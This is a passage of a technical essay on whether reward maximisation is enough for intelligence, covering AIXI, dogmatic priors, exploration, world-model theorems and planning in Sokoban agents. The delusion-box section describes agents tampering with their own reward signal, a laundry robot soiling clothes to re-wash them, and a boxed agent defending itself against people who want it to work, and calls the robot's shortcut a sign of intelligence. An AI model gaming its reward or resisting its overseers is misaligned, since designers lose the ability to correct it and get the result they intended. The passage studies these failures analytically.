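In his slides, Hutter argues that AIXI would also learn to predict sequences, play games such as chess, and exploit a weak opponent's mistakes. It could learn from labelled examples too, even though each reward carries little information. The shortest program that reproduces the examples has to contain the rule connecting them to their labels. AIXI would therefore learn the rule from its observations, and would need reward only to learn that it should answer with the labels.

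### Is AIXI intelligent by definition?

Shane Legg and Hutter defined intelligence in 2007 as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". According to Chen, they had collected and examined more than 70 earlier definitions. Their formula for it is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,V_\nu^\pi$$

where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ at the start of its life in environment $\nu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent scores well if it collects a lot of reward on average over all computable environments, with simple ones counting for more.

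This is the same sum that AIXI maximises before its first action, so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge. The charge of circularity is correct to that extent. "AIXI is the most intelligent agent" means only that the policy with the largest sum has the largest sum, so it cannot be evidence that maximising reward makes an agent intelligent.

The substantive claim is that the Legg-Hutter measure captures what people mean by intelligence. One reason to believe it is that the measure covers a huge variety of goals, as McCarthy's definition seems to require. Another is that the agent that scores highest on the measure learns, explores and plans, though none of these abilities appears in the formula.

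Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe a twin of AIXI that minimises expected reward, a case that counts against measuring intelligence by reward. They observe that scoring very low is exactly as hard as scoring very high, because replacing each reward $r$ with $1 - r$ turns a minimiser into a maximiser. The twin would have to learn, explore and plan as well as AIXI does, yet it gets the lowest score of all. So the measure combines an agent's capability with whether it aims for high reward.

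Chen objects that a definition of intelligence based on adaptation might include tardigrades, which withstand freezing and high pressure, and viruses that infect many species. This objection seems wrong for the Legg-Hutter measure, since a tardigrade would earn little reward in most computable tasks. Chen also argues that rewarding results overvalues greedy agents, citing the experiment in which children who put off eating a marshmallow received more of them later. That is true only if the examiner scores each moment separately, because reward summed over the whole experiment favours the child who waits.

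Chen's better objection is that a good result does not show whether the subject foresaw it. A child might get the extra marshmallows by mistake. Averaging over many environments makes luck less important, but it cannot rule out success without thought. Leike and Hutter show that an agent could get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by looking up AIXI's first $k$ actions in a stored table, if $k$ is large enough, because discounting makes the later rewards negligible. Anyone who denies that the table is intelligent must think that intelligence depends on how an agent produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. The behaviour claim would then be false about intelligence, though it could still be true about intelligent behaviour.

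Genewein and colleagues use AIXI as the upper limit of a scale that runs from human-level AI through superintelligence. They note that AIXI does not earn the most reward in every environment, and that a more specialised learner may beat it on a particular set of tests. AIXI is certain to win only as the range of tests widens, and only if both learners have the same data. They also acknowledge the criticism that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to work in ours.

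### Heaven and Hell

Even a perfect maximiser can do as badly as possible. In an example from Hutter's slides, an agent has two actions, and there are two possible environments. In one, an agent that starts with action 0 receives 1 point on every step, and an agent that starts with action 1 never receives any, whatever it does later. In the other, the rewards are reversed.

Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to the environment in which 0 is the right start, and no better estimate is available. It chooses 0 and expects 0.6 points per step. If it is in the other environment, it gets 0 points per step forever, while an agent that knew this from the start would get 1. The agent learns for certain which environment it is in from the first reward, but by then it can no longer improve its later rewards.

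The agent could not have experimented first, because the only possible experiment was the choice itself. Calling it stupid would be as unfair as blaming someone who picks the wrong one of two unmarked doors. But the example does rule out a general guarantee that a maximiser which starts out ignorant will eventually do about as well as one that knew its environment all along. Pure prediction has such a guarantee because, as in the umbrella example, a wrong choice today does not make things worse tomorrow.

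Learning can be very slow even when mistakes are reversible. If only one of about a million passwords earns a reward, and nothing in the agent's experience indicates which one, AIXI or any other agent may have to try hundreds of thousands of them.

### Bad priors

In Heaven and Hell, the agent's outcome depends entirely on its prior. In prediction, experience soon corrects a poor prior, because changing the programming language changes the total number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no similar guarantee, so we can't assume that experience will correct a poor prior even in more ordinary environments.

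They consider any prior that gives every computable environment some weight, however small. They then pick an arbitrary computable policy $\pi$, the dogma, and describe an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows $\pi$ but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. Their dogmatic prior gives this environment a weight of $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and the ordinary mixture of all environments a weight of $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}$, for a small $\varepsilon$.

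With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, AIXI starts out about 99 per cent sure that disobedience leads to hell. Obeying the dogma never changes this, because the two hypotheses make identical predictions for an obedient agent. If it disobeys, it can expect at most $0.01/1.01$, or just under 1 per cent, of the maximum reward. So AIXI follows the dogma as long as it expects more than 1 per cent of the maximum from obeying. For example, it will obey a dogma of doing nothing if that earns 2 per cent of the maximum.

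Leike and Hutter also apply this to a task in which the agent predicts a string of bits and earns 1 point for each correct answer. If the dogma gets only every third bit right, AIXI earns a third of the available reward, less than it would by tossing a coin. It performs badly because of its long horizon. An AIXI that counted only the next reward would succeed at this task. It would ignore the endless punishment that might follow disobedience, so it would disobey whenever it had learned that the dogma was about to give a wrong answer.

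These results undermine most of the senses in which AIXI is optimal. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior still maximises expected reward under that prior, but its score on the ordinary Legg-Hutter measure can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. The measure is just as easy to manipulate because it also uses a prior. Under a suitable prior, an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

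Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that *every* policy has this property. For any two different policies, some computable environment always gives the first a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0 from the point where their actions first differ. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of universal Turing machine.

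Leike and Hutter cannot find a good rule for excluding such a contrived machine, although they agree that it is an unnatural choice. One could require a short translation program between it and an ordinary machine, but the contrived machine could still pass this test. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it needs only 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs, and the translation in the other direction is fairly short if the dogma is simple. The test also requires first deciding which machine is the ordinary one.

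Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, write that researchers often treat the choice of machine as irrelevant in the limit, though it may matter in practice. The 2015 proofs suggest that the choice can matter in the limit too for an agent that chooses its own experiences. Genewein and colleagues' proposed remedy is to train a system on as much data as possible from interesting sources. This should help if the data show the results of actions the agent would not have tried itself.

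### Does a perfect maximiser eventually act well?

The underlying trouble is that AIXI can stop exploring too soon. It learns to predict the results of what it does, but not necessarily of what it never does. One might still ask for an agent that learns to act optimally in the end, whatever its prior. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions of this demand for deterministic computable environments. Let $V^*_\mu$ be the value of the best policy in the true environment $\mu$, let $V^\pi_\mu$ be the value of the agent's own policy, and let $h_t$ be the agent's history up to step $t$. The strong version requires the shortfall to vanish:

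$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\bigl[V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t)\bigr] = 0$$

The weak version requires only the average shortfall to vanish, so the agent may go on making serious mistakes as long as they become rare:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl[V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t)\bigr] = 0$$

No agent can meet the strong version under any computable discount. Lattimore and Hutter prove this by starting with an environment in which the action "up" pays 0.5 and "down" pays 0. An agent that meets the strong version there must eventually stop making long runs of "down". They then construct a second environment, identical up to that point, in which every further "down" pays 1 after a long enough run of "down". The agent never makes such a run, so it never discovers the higher reward. Its value stays at or below 0.5, while always choosing "down" is worth at least 0.75.

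Whether any agent can meet the weak version depends on the discount. Lattimore and Hutter's agent meets it with the usual discount factor $\gamma$. It mostly follows the best policy for the first environment on its list that fits its history. At step $k$ it starts a burst of random actions with probability $1/k$, and the burst lasts about $\log k$ steps. Because the effective horizon stays the same, the bursts eventually become long enough for the agent to discover anything that matters to it, while they take up a share of its time that shrinks towards zero.

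If the reward at step $k$ instead has weight $1/(k(k+1))$, the effective horizon grows with the agent's age, so at step 1,000 the agent looks about 1,000 steps ahead. To find out whether a long run of "down" unlocks something, it may have to choose "down" from step 1,000 to step 2,000, and later from step 1,000,000 to step 2,000,000. Exploration on this scale never becomes a negligible part of the agent's life, and Lattimore and Hutter prove that no agent can meet even the weak version.

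A more far-sighted agent can be harder to satisfy, because it cares about opportunities that take longer to discover. This is not true in every class of environments. Hutter shows that in Markov decision processes where the agent can always return to any state, a growing horizon helps a Bayesian agent like AIXI become optimal. Mistakes there are reversible, and a longer future makes it worth exploring for longer.

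Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI fails the weak version. Adding exploration can fix this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights and acts as if that one were real. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) describe an agent that takes a random action with a small fixed probability at every step. They prove that its shortfall eventually stays below any margin $\varepsilon$ chosen in advance, provided its hypotheses include a correct account of the returns its own policy will produce. No such guarantee holds for AIXI for any margin below a quarter of the maximum.

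These agents are not simply wiser than AIXI. Lattimore and Hutter admit that an agent which walks into an inescapable hell counts as optimal from then on, since no policy could do better there. Leike and Hutter add that one such explorer has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Someone who refuses to eat a mushroom to find out whether it is poisonous may never learn the answer, but we would not usually consider them less intelligent for refusing.

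### The delusion box

AIXI's failures so far have all come from ignorance, but in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau describe a problem that arises even if the agent knows its environment perfectly. They add a "delusion box" to the environment, between the world and the agent's senses. The agent can program the box to replace its observations and rewards with any it chooses.

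Suppose an agent earns 0.8 points per step by doing its job, and the maximum reward is 1. It could instead spend 10 steps without reward to reach the box and then receive 1 point per step. Over $T$ steps the box gives $T - 10$ points and the job gives $0.8\,T$, so the box is better if $T$ is more than 50. A perfect long-term maximiser would therefore leave its job, though a myopic agent would stay. Silver and colleagues place the reward outside the agent, but that does not prevent this if the agent can reach the reward signal by acting on the world.

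Chen treats a similar case as evidence against defining intelligence by reward. A laundry robot rewarded for cleaning dirty clothes might soil clean ones so that it can wash them again. Chen thinks this disregard for everything except the reward is not what we mean by intelligence.

This seems to confuse how well an agent pursues a goal with whether the goal is worth pursuing. The robot has found a better way to get its reward than its designer thought of, which if anything is a sign of intelligence. The designer made the mistake, by rewarding washing when the aim was clean clothes. Similarly, an agent in a delusion box fails at its job but achieves the objective its designer gave it. Ring and Orseau also argue that it would not necessarily become idle. Under reasonable assumptions, it would behave like an agent whose only task is to survive, because it can collect reward only while it and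 the box exist. Defending both against people who want it to do its job could take a great deal of intelligence.

The box is still a problem for the claim that reward produces intelligence. If the box is easy to reach and nobody threatens it, the best policy is to program it once and then do almost nothing. The pebble collector would have no reason to learn about tides or build a corporation if it could make its pebble counter go up without collecting pebbles. This is a more general form of the shortcut problem, since such a shortcut may exist wherever the agent can reach the equipment that delivers its reward.

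One possible remedy is to change what the agent maximises. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalises AIXI by replacing rewards with a utility that the designer assigns to each whole history of actions and observations. This alone does not solve the problem, because Ring and Orseau found that an agent whose goal depends on its observations also uses the box to give itself observations that satisfy its goal. The designer could assign a low utility to histories in which the agent operates the box, but would have to know in advance which actions operate it.

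Of Ring and Orseau's four agents, only the knowledge-seeking one behaved as they intended. It has no use for the delusion box, because it can learn nothing from observations it programmed itself. In Hutter's version, the reward at each step is how much a new observation changes the agent's weights on the possible environments. The agent therefore still maximises a sum of rewards, which suggests that the trouble with the delusion box comes from what the reward measures rather than from maximisation itself. Hutter adds in his slides that this agent learns to predict the results even of actions it does not take, which AIXI with a dogmatic prior fails to do. But it pursues only knowledge, so a designer could not use it for other tasks, such as doing laundry.

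## Must a long-horizon reward maximiser plan or model its world?

An agent that maximises long-term reward does not necessarily plan. AIXI plans because Hutter's formula prescribes a method as well as an objective, but a stored table of AIXI's first actions can come arbitrarily close to its score. In a Markov decision process, a table can match a planner exactly by listing the action the planner would choose in each state, whatever horizon or discount factor the planner uses.

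Such a table may be small or impossibly large. If the environment involves no chance and always starts in the same state, the table needs only one action per step, or 50 entries for a 50-step task. If chance is involved, it needs an entry for each state that could occur, about $10^{20}$ for backgammon. An agent that cannot see the whole state may need an entry for each history. With 10 possible observations per step, 20 steps can produce $10^{20}$ different sequences of observations.

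An agent with limited memory cannot store a table of that size, so it has to compute its actions from something smaller. This makes planning more plausible, because the rules of backgammon and a search procedure take up far less memory than the table. But limited memory does not make planning necessary, since a few rules of thumb might be enough, as three were for the vacuum cleaner in the two-square world.

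An agent in an unknown environment could also follow a table, because a table can have entries for histories. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the history is useful in such an environment even to an agent that sees the whole state, because past transitions help identify how the environment works. The best policy for the two levers in the AIXI example fits in a very short table of histories. An agent following this table would seem to learn, though somebody else had decided in advance how it should respond to each result.

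Whoever filled in the table had to know something about the environment, and some of that knowledge must be in the entries. Mathematicians can work out how much knowledge the entries contain without knowing the agent's mechanism, but researchers have to look inside an agent to find out whether it plans.

Zhu warns that "world model" has become an ambiguous term, which people apply to video generators, learned simulators and even ordinary policies. The theorems about reward and goals concern whether one can predict the results of actions from the information in the policy, whatever form that information takes.

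### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. If the title were literally true, any agent that earned its reward by controlling a system would have to be a model of that system.

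Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that Conant and Ashby's theorem proves much less than its title suggests. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its system as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy, one that always gives the same response to the same state. Conant and Ashby count that policy as a model of the system. But a policy of pressing the same button in every state is also deterministic, and nobody could use it to predict anything about the system.

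Later versions of the good regulator theorem are stated more carefully. According to the main theorem of *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), a machine regulates successfully if and only if an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them roughly as Bayes' rule requires. The theorem guarantees only that such an interpretation exists. A simpler interpretation may make more sense, and the environment described by the supposed beliefs may differ from the real one.

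Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, compares the length of the shortest program that reproduces a system's output when the regulator is present and when it is absent. Under the theory, the more the regulator shortens that program, the more likely the regulator and the system are to share information, though this is not certain. Ruffini also measures success by how simple the output is, which may have little to do with reward.

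### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about agents that can pursue many different goals. Their environment is a Markov decision process without rewards, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal, and its policy depends on both the goal and the history. A goal is a sequence of steps to complete in order, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

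The agent can be imperfect. Its failure rate is at most $\delta$ if, for every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

Let $P$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. An observer who gives the agent goals and watches its choices can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ with a limited error:

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

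For a perfect agent ($\delta = 0$) with goals of depth 50 and a true probability of 0.5, the observer's estimate of that probability is off by at most $\sqrt{0.5/49}$, or about 0.10. If the agent's failure rate is 0.5, the maximum error rises to 0.14. For the perfect agent at depth 5,000, it falls to 0.01. For any failure rate below 1, the observer can make the estimate as accurate as they like by using deep enough goals, provided the agent's failure rate doesn't rise on those goals.

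The observer can repeat the procedure for every state, action and outcome, and so reconstruct the whole environment from the agent's choices. In this sense, the policy contains a world model. Rare events are a partial exception. If $P$ is 0.001, the error for the perfect agent at depth 50 can reach 0.0064, six times the probability, so the agent might treat the event as impossible.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two tasks. Both require it to try action $a$ in state $s$ a fixed number of times, say 20, returning to $s$ after each attempt. It completes one task if outcome $s'$ occurs at most $k$ times, and the other if $s'$ occurs more than $k$ times. Its first move commits it to one of them, since one task begins with action $a$ and the other with a different action $b$. After that it cannot influence the odds, so its best choice is the task it is more likely to complete.

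The observer raises $k$ from 0 until the agent switches its bet. Suppose $P$ is 0.35. The chance of at most 6 occurrences in 20 attempts is about 0.42, and the chance of at most 7 is about 0.60. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more than 6" when $k$ is 6 and on "at most 7" when $k$ is 7. The switch happens at 7, so the observer estimates $P$ as 7/20, which is exactly right. An imperfect agent may switch somewhat too early or too late, which is why the error grows with $\delta$.

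### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. They are arguing partly against the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who claimed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge without internal representations. If Richens and colleagues are right, learning to achieve a wide range of goals is at least as hard as learning how the world works.

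This does not answer the lookup-table objection. A huge table with an action for every goal and history would pass the test as well as a planner, and it would contain the same world model, spread across its entries. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. But the table can no longer serve as an example of competence without information.

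The theorem is also about agents that are good at many goals, whereas the reward-is-enough hypothesis concerns an agent with a single reward. A single reward can still require an agent to be good at many goals if the environment supplies them. Suppose that an employer gives an agent a series of instructions, and 1 point for each one it carries out. To maximise its reward, the agent would have to be good at carrying out every instruction it might receive. If the instructions included the either-or tasks, the theorem would apply. The pebble collector receives no instructions, so the theorem does not apply to it unless its search for pebbles poses equally varied problems. This is a more exact version of the premise about rich environments, because the proof specifies which tasks are varied enough.

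Even a complete set of transition probabilities can leave out what causes what. If two features of an environment always change together, the probabilities may fit equally well whichever one affects the other, and an agent can achieve every goal in that environment without knowing which does. Richens and Tom Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent does need causal knowledge if it must also adapt to changes in the environment itself.

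Richens and colleagues tested their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience, then reconstructed the environment from the agents' choices alone. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the greatest depth at which an agent still did well on average. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about the failure rate.

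However, each of these agents had learned an explicit model from its experience and used it to plan its actions. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one, but it is not evidence that agents trained without a model acquire one.

### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions. If the agent may act at random, the proof requires a failure rate below one-half, because an agent that chose between the two tasks by tossing a coin would have a failure rate of at most one-half, and an observer would learn nothing from its choices. Below that limit, the error still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

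The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the agent can carry out either task by moving at random, because it will sooner or later reach $s$ and try $a$ there. It only has to decide which task to attempt, and for that it needs to know $P$. Since the goals refer to the hidden states, the agent may complete its task without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it would not always need to know the underlying world.

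Wandering at random is good enough only because nothing penalises delay. Cifuentes warns that the result about hidden states might be false with a time penalty. Discounting is such a penalty, so we cannot assume that the result holds for an agent that maximises a discounted sum.

Cifuentes also simplifies the test for deterministic agents. The observer offers the agent a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures, where success means reaching $s'$. If a perfect agent prefers one success to two failures in a row, then $P \ge (1-P)^2$, so $P$ is at least 0.38. Longer runs narrow the range, and the error shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$, faster than in the original theorem. With this simpler test, an observer can recover a model from an agent that is competent at fewer kinds of goal than Richens and colleagues assumed.

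### Agents that look one step ahead

For goals of depth 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no useful limit on the error. To check whether this is more than a quirk of the formula, Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem about myopic agents, whose goals must come true immediately after the first action. An observer cannot bound any transition probability from the choices of a perfect myopic agent. They infer that myopic agents do not need to learn a world model, and that one becomes necessary only for goals that take several steps.

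The proof uses environments in which all actions have the same effects. Every action is then equally good for any immediate goal, so any choice the agent makes is optimal. This is true whatever the probability that a particular state comes next, from 0 to 1. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can never rule out such an environment, so they cannot rule out any value for that probability.

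Even so, a perfect myopic agent needs some knowledge. If it picks $a$ over $b$ when asked to reach $s'$, then $a$ must be at least as likely as $b$ to lead there. The agent ranks its actions correctly, which is enough to choose between them, but an observer cannot infer the underlying probabilities from its choices.

### How much one reward requires

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, study an agent that maximises a single reward, a case closer to the reward-is-enough hypothesis. They treat every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely for an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions. (Here $n$ is the number of states, not the depth of goals.) They then ask how much an observer learns about the environment from being told the optimal policy.

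The answer is exactly

$$n \log_2 m \ \text{bits}$$

where each bit halves the range of possible environments. This holds for any reward that depends on the state and is not the same in every state. With 20 states and 5 actions, it comes to about 46 bits.

The proof uses a symmetry between policies. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, there are $m^n$ deterministic policies that choose by the current state alone, or about 95 trillion for 20 states and 5 actions. If policy A is best in one environment, we can make any other policy B best by swapping the effects of their chosen actions in every state where they differ. B then produces the same results in the new environment as A did in the old one. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of environments. Ties make up a negligible share, so learning which policy is best narrows the possible environments to $1/m^n$ of the total.

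It also takes $n \log_2 m$ bits to write the policy down, since the agent chooses one of $m$ actions in each of $n$ states. An optimal policy therefore cannot hold more information about the environment than it already does. The proof applies equally to a lookup table, and Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form in which an agent stores the information.

The optimal policy's 46 bits are very little information compared with the $nm(n-1)$, or 1,900, independent transition probabilities in an environment of this size. The gap widens in larger environments. With 1,000 states and 5 actions, the optimal policy carries about 2,300 bits, while there are nearly 5 million independent probabilities. An agent that maximises one reward has to reflect its environment to some extent, but its policy alone is not enough to simulate that environment.

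More surprisingly, the figure does not depend on the horizon, so by this measure a far-sighted agent needs no more information than a myopic one. Harwood and colleagues obtain $n \log_2 m$ bits for discounted sums with any discount factor between 0 and 1, for finite sums, and for the long-run average. They obtain it even for a single step, provided the agent might start in any state. Otherwise, its choices in states where it never starts would not affect its reward, so several policies would do equally well.

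Suppose an environment has two states and two actions, and one state gives more reward than the other. In each state, the best policy takes the action more likely to lead to the higher-reward state. An observer can learn from the policy which action that is in each state, and these two facts are the 2 bits. The observer can't learn any of the four transition probabilities from it. A myopic agent would make the same choices, so its policy carries the same 2 bits.

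With more states, myopic and far-sighted agents often choose differently. Their policies then carry the same amount of information, but about different things. The myopic agent's choices depend on which action brings the best next state, while the far-sighted agent's depend on where each action leads in the long run, which involves many transition probabilities at once. The number of bits doesn't reflect this difference, which may greatly affect how hard the policy is to find.

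### Do the two results conflict?

Richens and colleagues find that an observer can learn nothing about any single probability from a myopic agent, while Harwood and colleagues find that a one-step maximiser carries as much information as any other. Both findings are correct because the two groups measure different things.

Richens and colleagues ask for a guarantee that holds in every environment, including those where all actions have the same effects. Harwood and colleagues average over environments, and a random draw almost never produces such exact ties. If an observer learns only that $a$ is at least as likely as $b$ to lead to $s'$, this rules out half of the possibilities, which is one bit of information. But the probability for $a$ could still be anything from 0 to 1, as long as the probability for $b$ is no higher. An observer can therefore gain information about the environment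 without bounding any single probability in it.

If a world model has to give approximate probabilities, myopic agents do not need one, but neither does an agent that maximises a single reward, however far ahead it looks. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the combination of many goals with depth forces an agent to have accurate probabilities. A bet on 20 attempts forces the agent to distinguish probabilities that a bet on one attempt would not, and the observer can vary the bet until the agent has revealed what it knows.

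Harwood and colleagues' result has limits too. It covers only perfect policies that are deterministic, use no memory and have access to the whole state. They have not yet worked out how much information an agent needs to earn nearly the maximum reward, and it could be much less. The figure also depends on what an observer believes before learning the policy. It holds if the observer starts from ignorance or from other beliefs that treat all the actions alike, but an observer who already knew the environment would learn nothing about it from the policy.

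### Benchmarks that need little planning

None of these theorems settles whether trained agents plan. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) gives a reason to think that many of them don't need to. The team collected 155 standard test tasks, all deterministic and between 10 and 200 steps long: 67 from Atari video games, 55 from a set of generated games called Procgen, and 33 small grid worlds. They listed every state of every task, tens of millions in the largest, to calculate values exactly.

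A very simple agent can choose the action that would give the highest average return if it took that action now and acted at random ever after. Such an agent takes the long-term return into account but never works out what it should do later. Its choices are optimal in 104 of the 155 tasks, about two-thirds.

An agent that judges each option by the average reward from acting at random afterwards can choose badly. Suppose one door leads to a room with ten switches, one of which gives 10 points and the rest nothing, while another door gives 2 points at once. Pressing a switch at random earns 1 point on average, so the agent takes the 2 points. A planner would see that it could press the right switch and get 10.

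PPO, a popular learning algorithm, found an optimal policy in 95 of the tasks within 5 million steps. The simple method would have been enough in 80 of those 95. PPO succeeded in only 15 of the 51 tasks where the simple method is not optimal. For nearly all of the tasks, searching a few steps ahead before assuming random behaviour would be enough.

Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a measure of difficulty called the "effective horizon", which combines the number of steps an agent must search with the number of random trials it needs to evaluate what comes after them. The same term usually refers to a different quantity, $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, Laidlaw's effective horizon is at most 10.2. In the worst case, an algorithm might need about $10^{25}$ steps of experience to solve a task of that length with three actions, but PPO needed fewer than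 1.5 million for Freeway.

A distant reward does not by itself make deep search necessary. Suppose every correct move earns 1 point, but the agent receives its points only at the end of the game. If the agent plays at random after its first move, its final score will still be higher on average when that move was correct. The agent can therefore tell which first move is better without planning the rest of the game.

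High scores on such benchmarks are therefore weaker evidence of planning. The simple method would often have sufficed, though this does not prove that PPO works that way. Since the tasks are deterministic, a stored list of actions would also have been enough for each. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), extends the approach to environments that involve chance.

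Later work has found the same pattern in language models. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) treats solving a mathematics problem as a tree in which each action adds to the text and only a correct final answer is rewarded. The simple method is always optimal in this setting. An action's value under random behaviour is the probability of then reaching a correct answer by chance, which is above zero only if a correct answer is reachable, so an agent that always takes the highest-valued action never enters a dead end. The problem in the example with the doors cannot arise, because all correct answers earn the same reward. However, the theorem assumes exact values, which are hard to estimate when random text almost never contains a correct answer.

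### Planning inside a Sokoban agent

Other researchers have looked for planning directly. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a neural network that had learned the puzzle game Sokoban from 250 million steps of play. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid with walls, and a push that looks good at the time can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network's training was model-free, meaning that nobody gave it a world model or a search procedure.

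They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the network's internal activity. For each square of the grid, a probe predicted whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. Other probes predicted how the agent would move. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the network's activity contained information about the agent's future moves that a simple classifier could not get from the position.

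Next, they made the agent stand still for five steps before it played. The probes' predictions improved steadily during the pause, as expected if the agent were refining a plan. The decoded plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some examples, the agent started on an obvious route, appeared to find it blocked, and replaced it with a longer one. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is the weakest part of the case because it consists of selected examples.

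The strongest evidence that the agent's plans help to cause its behaviour comes from changing them. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. They then altered the network's activity so that it represented the short path as one the agent would never take, and the first square of the long path as one it would. When they did this in the network's last layer, the agent solved the level by the long path 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent for random alterations of similar size. When they tried to make the agent push a box along a longer route, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent.

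*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of how a Sokoban network plans. Some of the network's channels store the direction in which a box will move from each square. The connections between these channels encode how each action changes a position, forming part of a world model. If a route fails, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can take over. Training on reward apparently led a model-free learner to acquire both a partial model and a way of searching with it.

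Sokoban may encourage planning more than the benchmark tasks do because the agent has to solve levels it has never seen, where a stored list of moves is useless. The network's design probably helps too. Its internal layout matches the squares of the board, and it repeats its calculation three times before each move. Both features suit a step-by-step search, so Roitblat could fairly say that the designers supplied part of the solution. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a version without the repeated calculation, in a different type of network, and in a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

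## Can every goal be written as a sum of rewards?

It is easy to write the goal of Sokoban as a reward by giving the agent 1 point when every box is on a target. According to Sutton's reward hypothesis, people can write every goal as a reward. Whether he is right depends on what counts as a goal and how much of the past can affect the reward.

### Goals as preferences

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a ranking of histories of observations and actions. Because chance affects what happens, the ranking also has to cover gambles, such as a 50 per cent chance of each of two histories. For example, someone whose goal is to pass an exam ranks a 90 per cent chance of passing above an 80 per cent chance.

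The ranking does not depend on the environment. The environment determines which histories are possible and how likely each policy makes them, and one policy serves the goal better than another if its gamble over histories ranks higher. For goals with no end date, Bowling and colleagues compare policies over longer and longer histories, and count one as better if it is better at every length beyond some point.

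One objection to ranking histories is that they leave out what might have happened. If someone takes a short cut over thin ice and the ice holds, it is unclear whether to judge the walk by its result or by its risk. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore ranks pairs of a starting state and a policy, which still include all the risks. Both approaches lead to much the same mathematics.

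### Four axioms

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found out which rankings of gambles an average can represent. They proved that a ranking matches the expected value of some score, the utility, if and only if it satisfies four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
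- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than the same toss between B and C, whatever C is and however the coin is weighted.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Continuity lets us turn a ranking of outcomes into numerical utilities. Suppose someone likes apples best, then bananas, then chocolate. We can give the apple a utility of 1 and the chocolate 0. If this person is indifferent between a banana and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of an apple and a 30 per cent chance of chocolate, the banana's utility is 0.7.

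People's actual choices often violate these axioms. Bowling and colleagues answer that a goal is different from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so a person can have a consistent goal and pursue it inconsistently.

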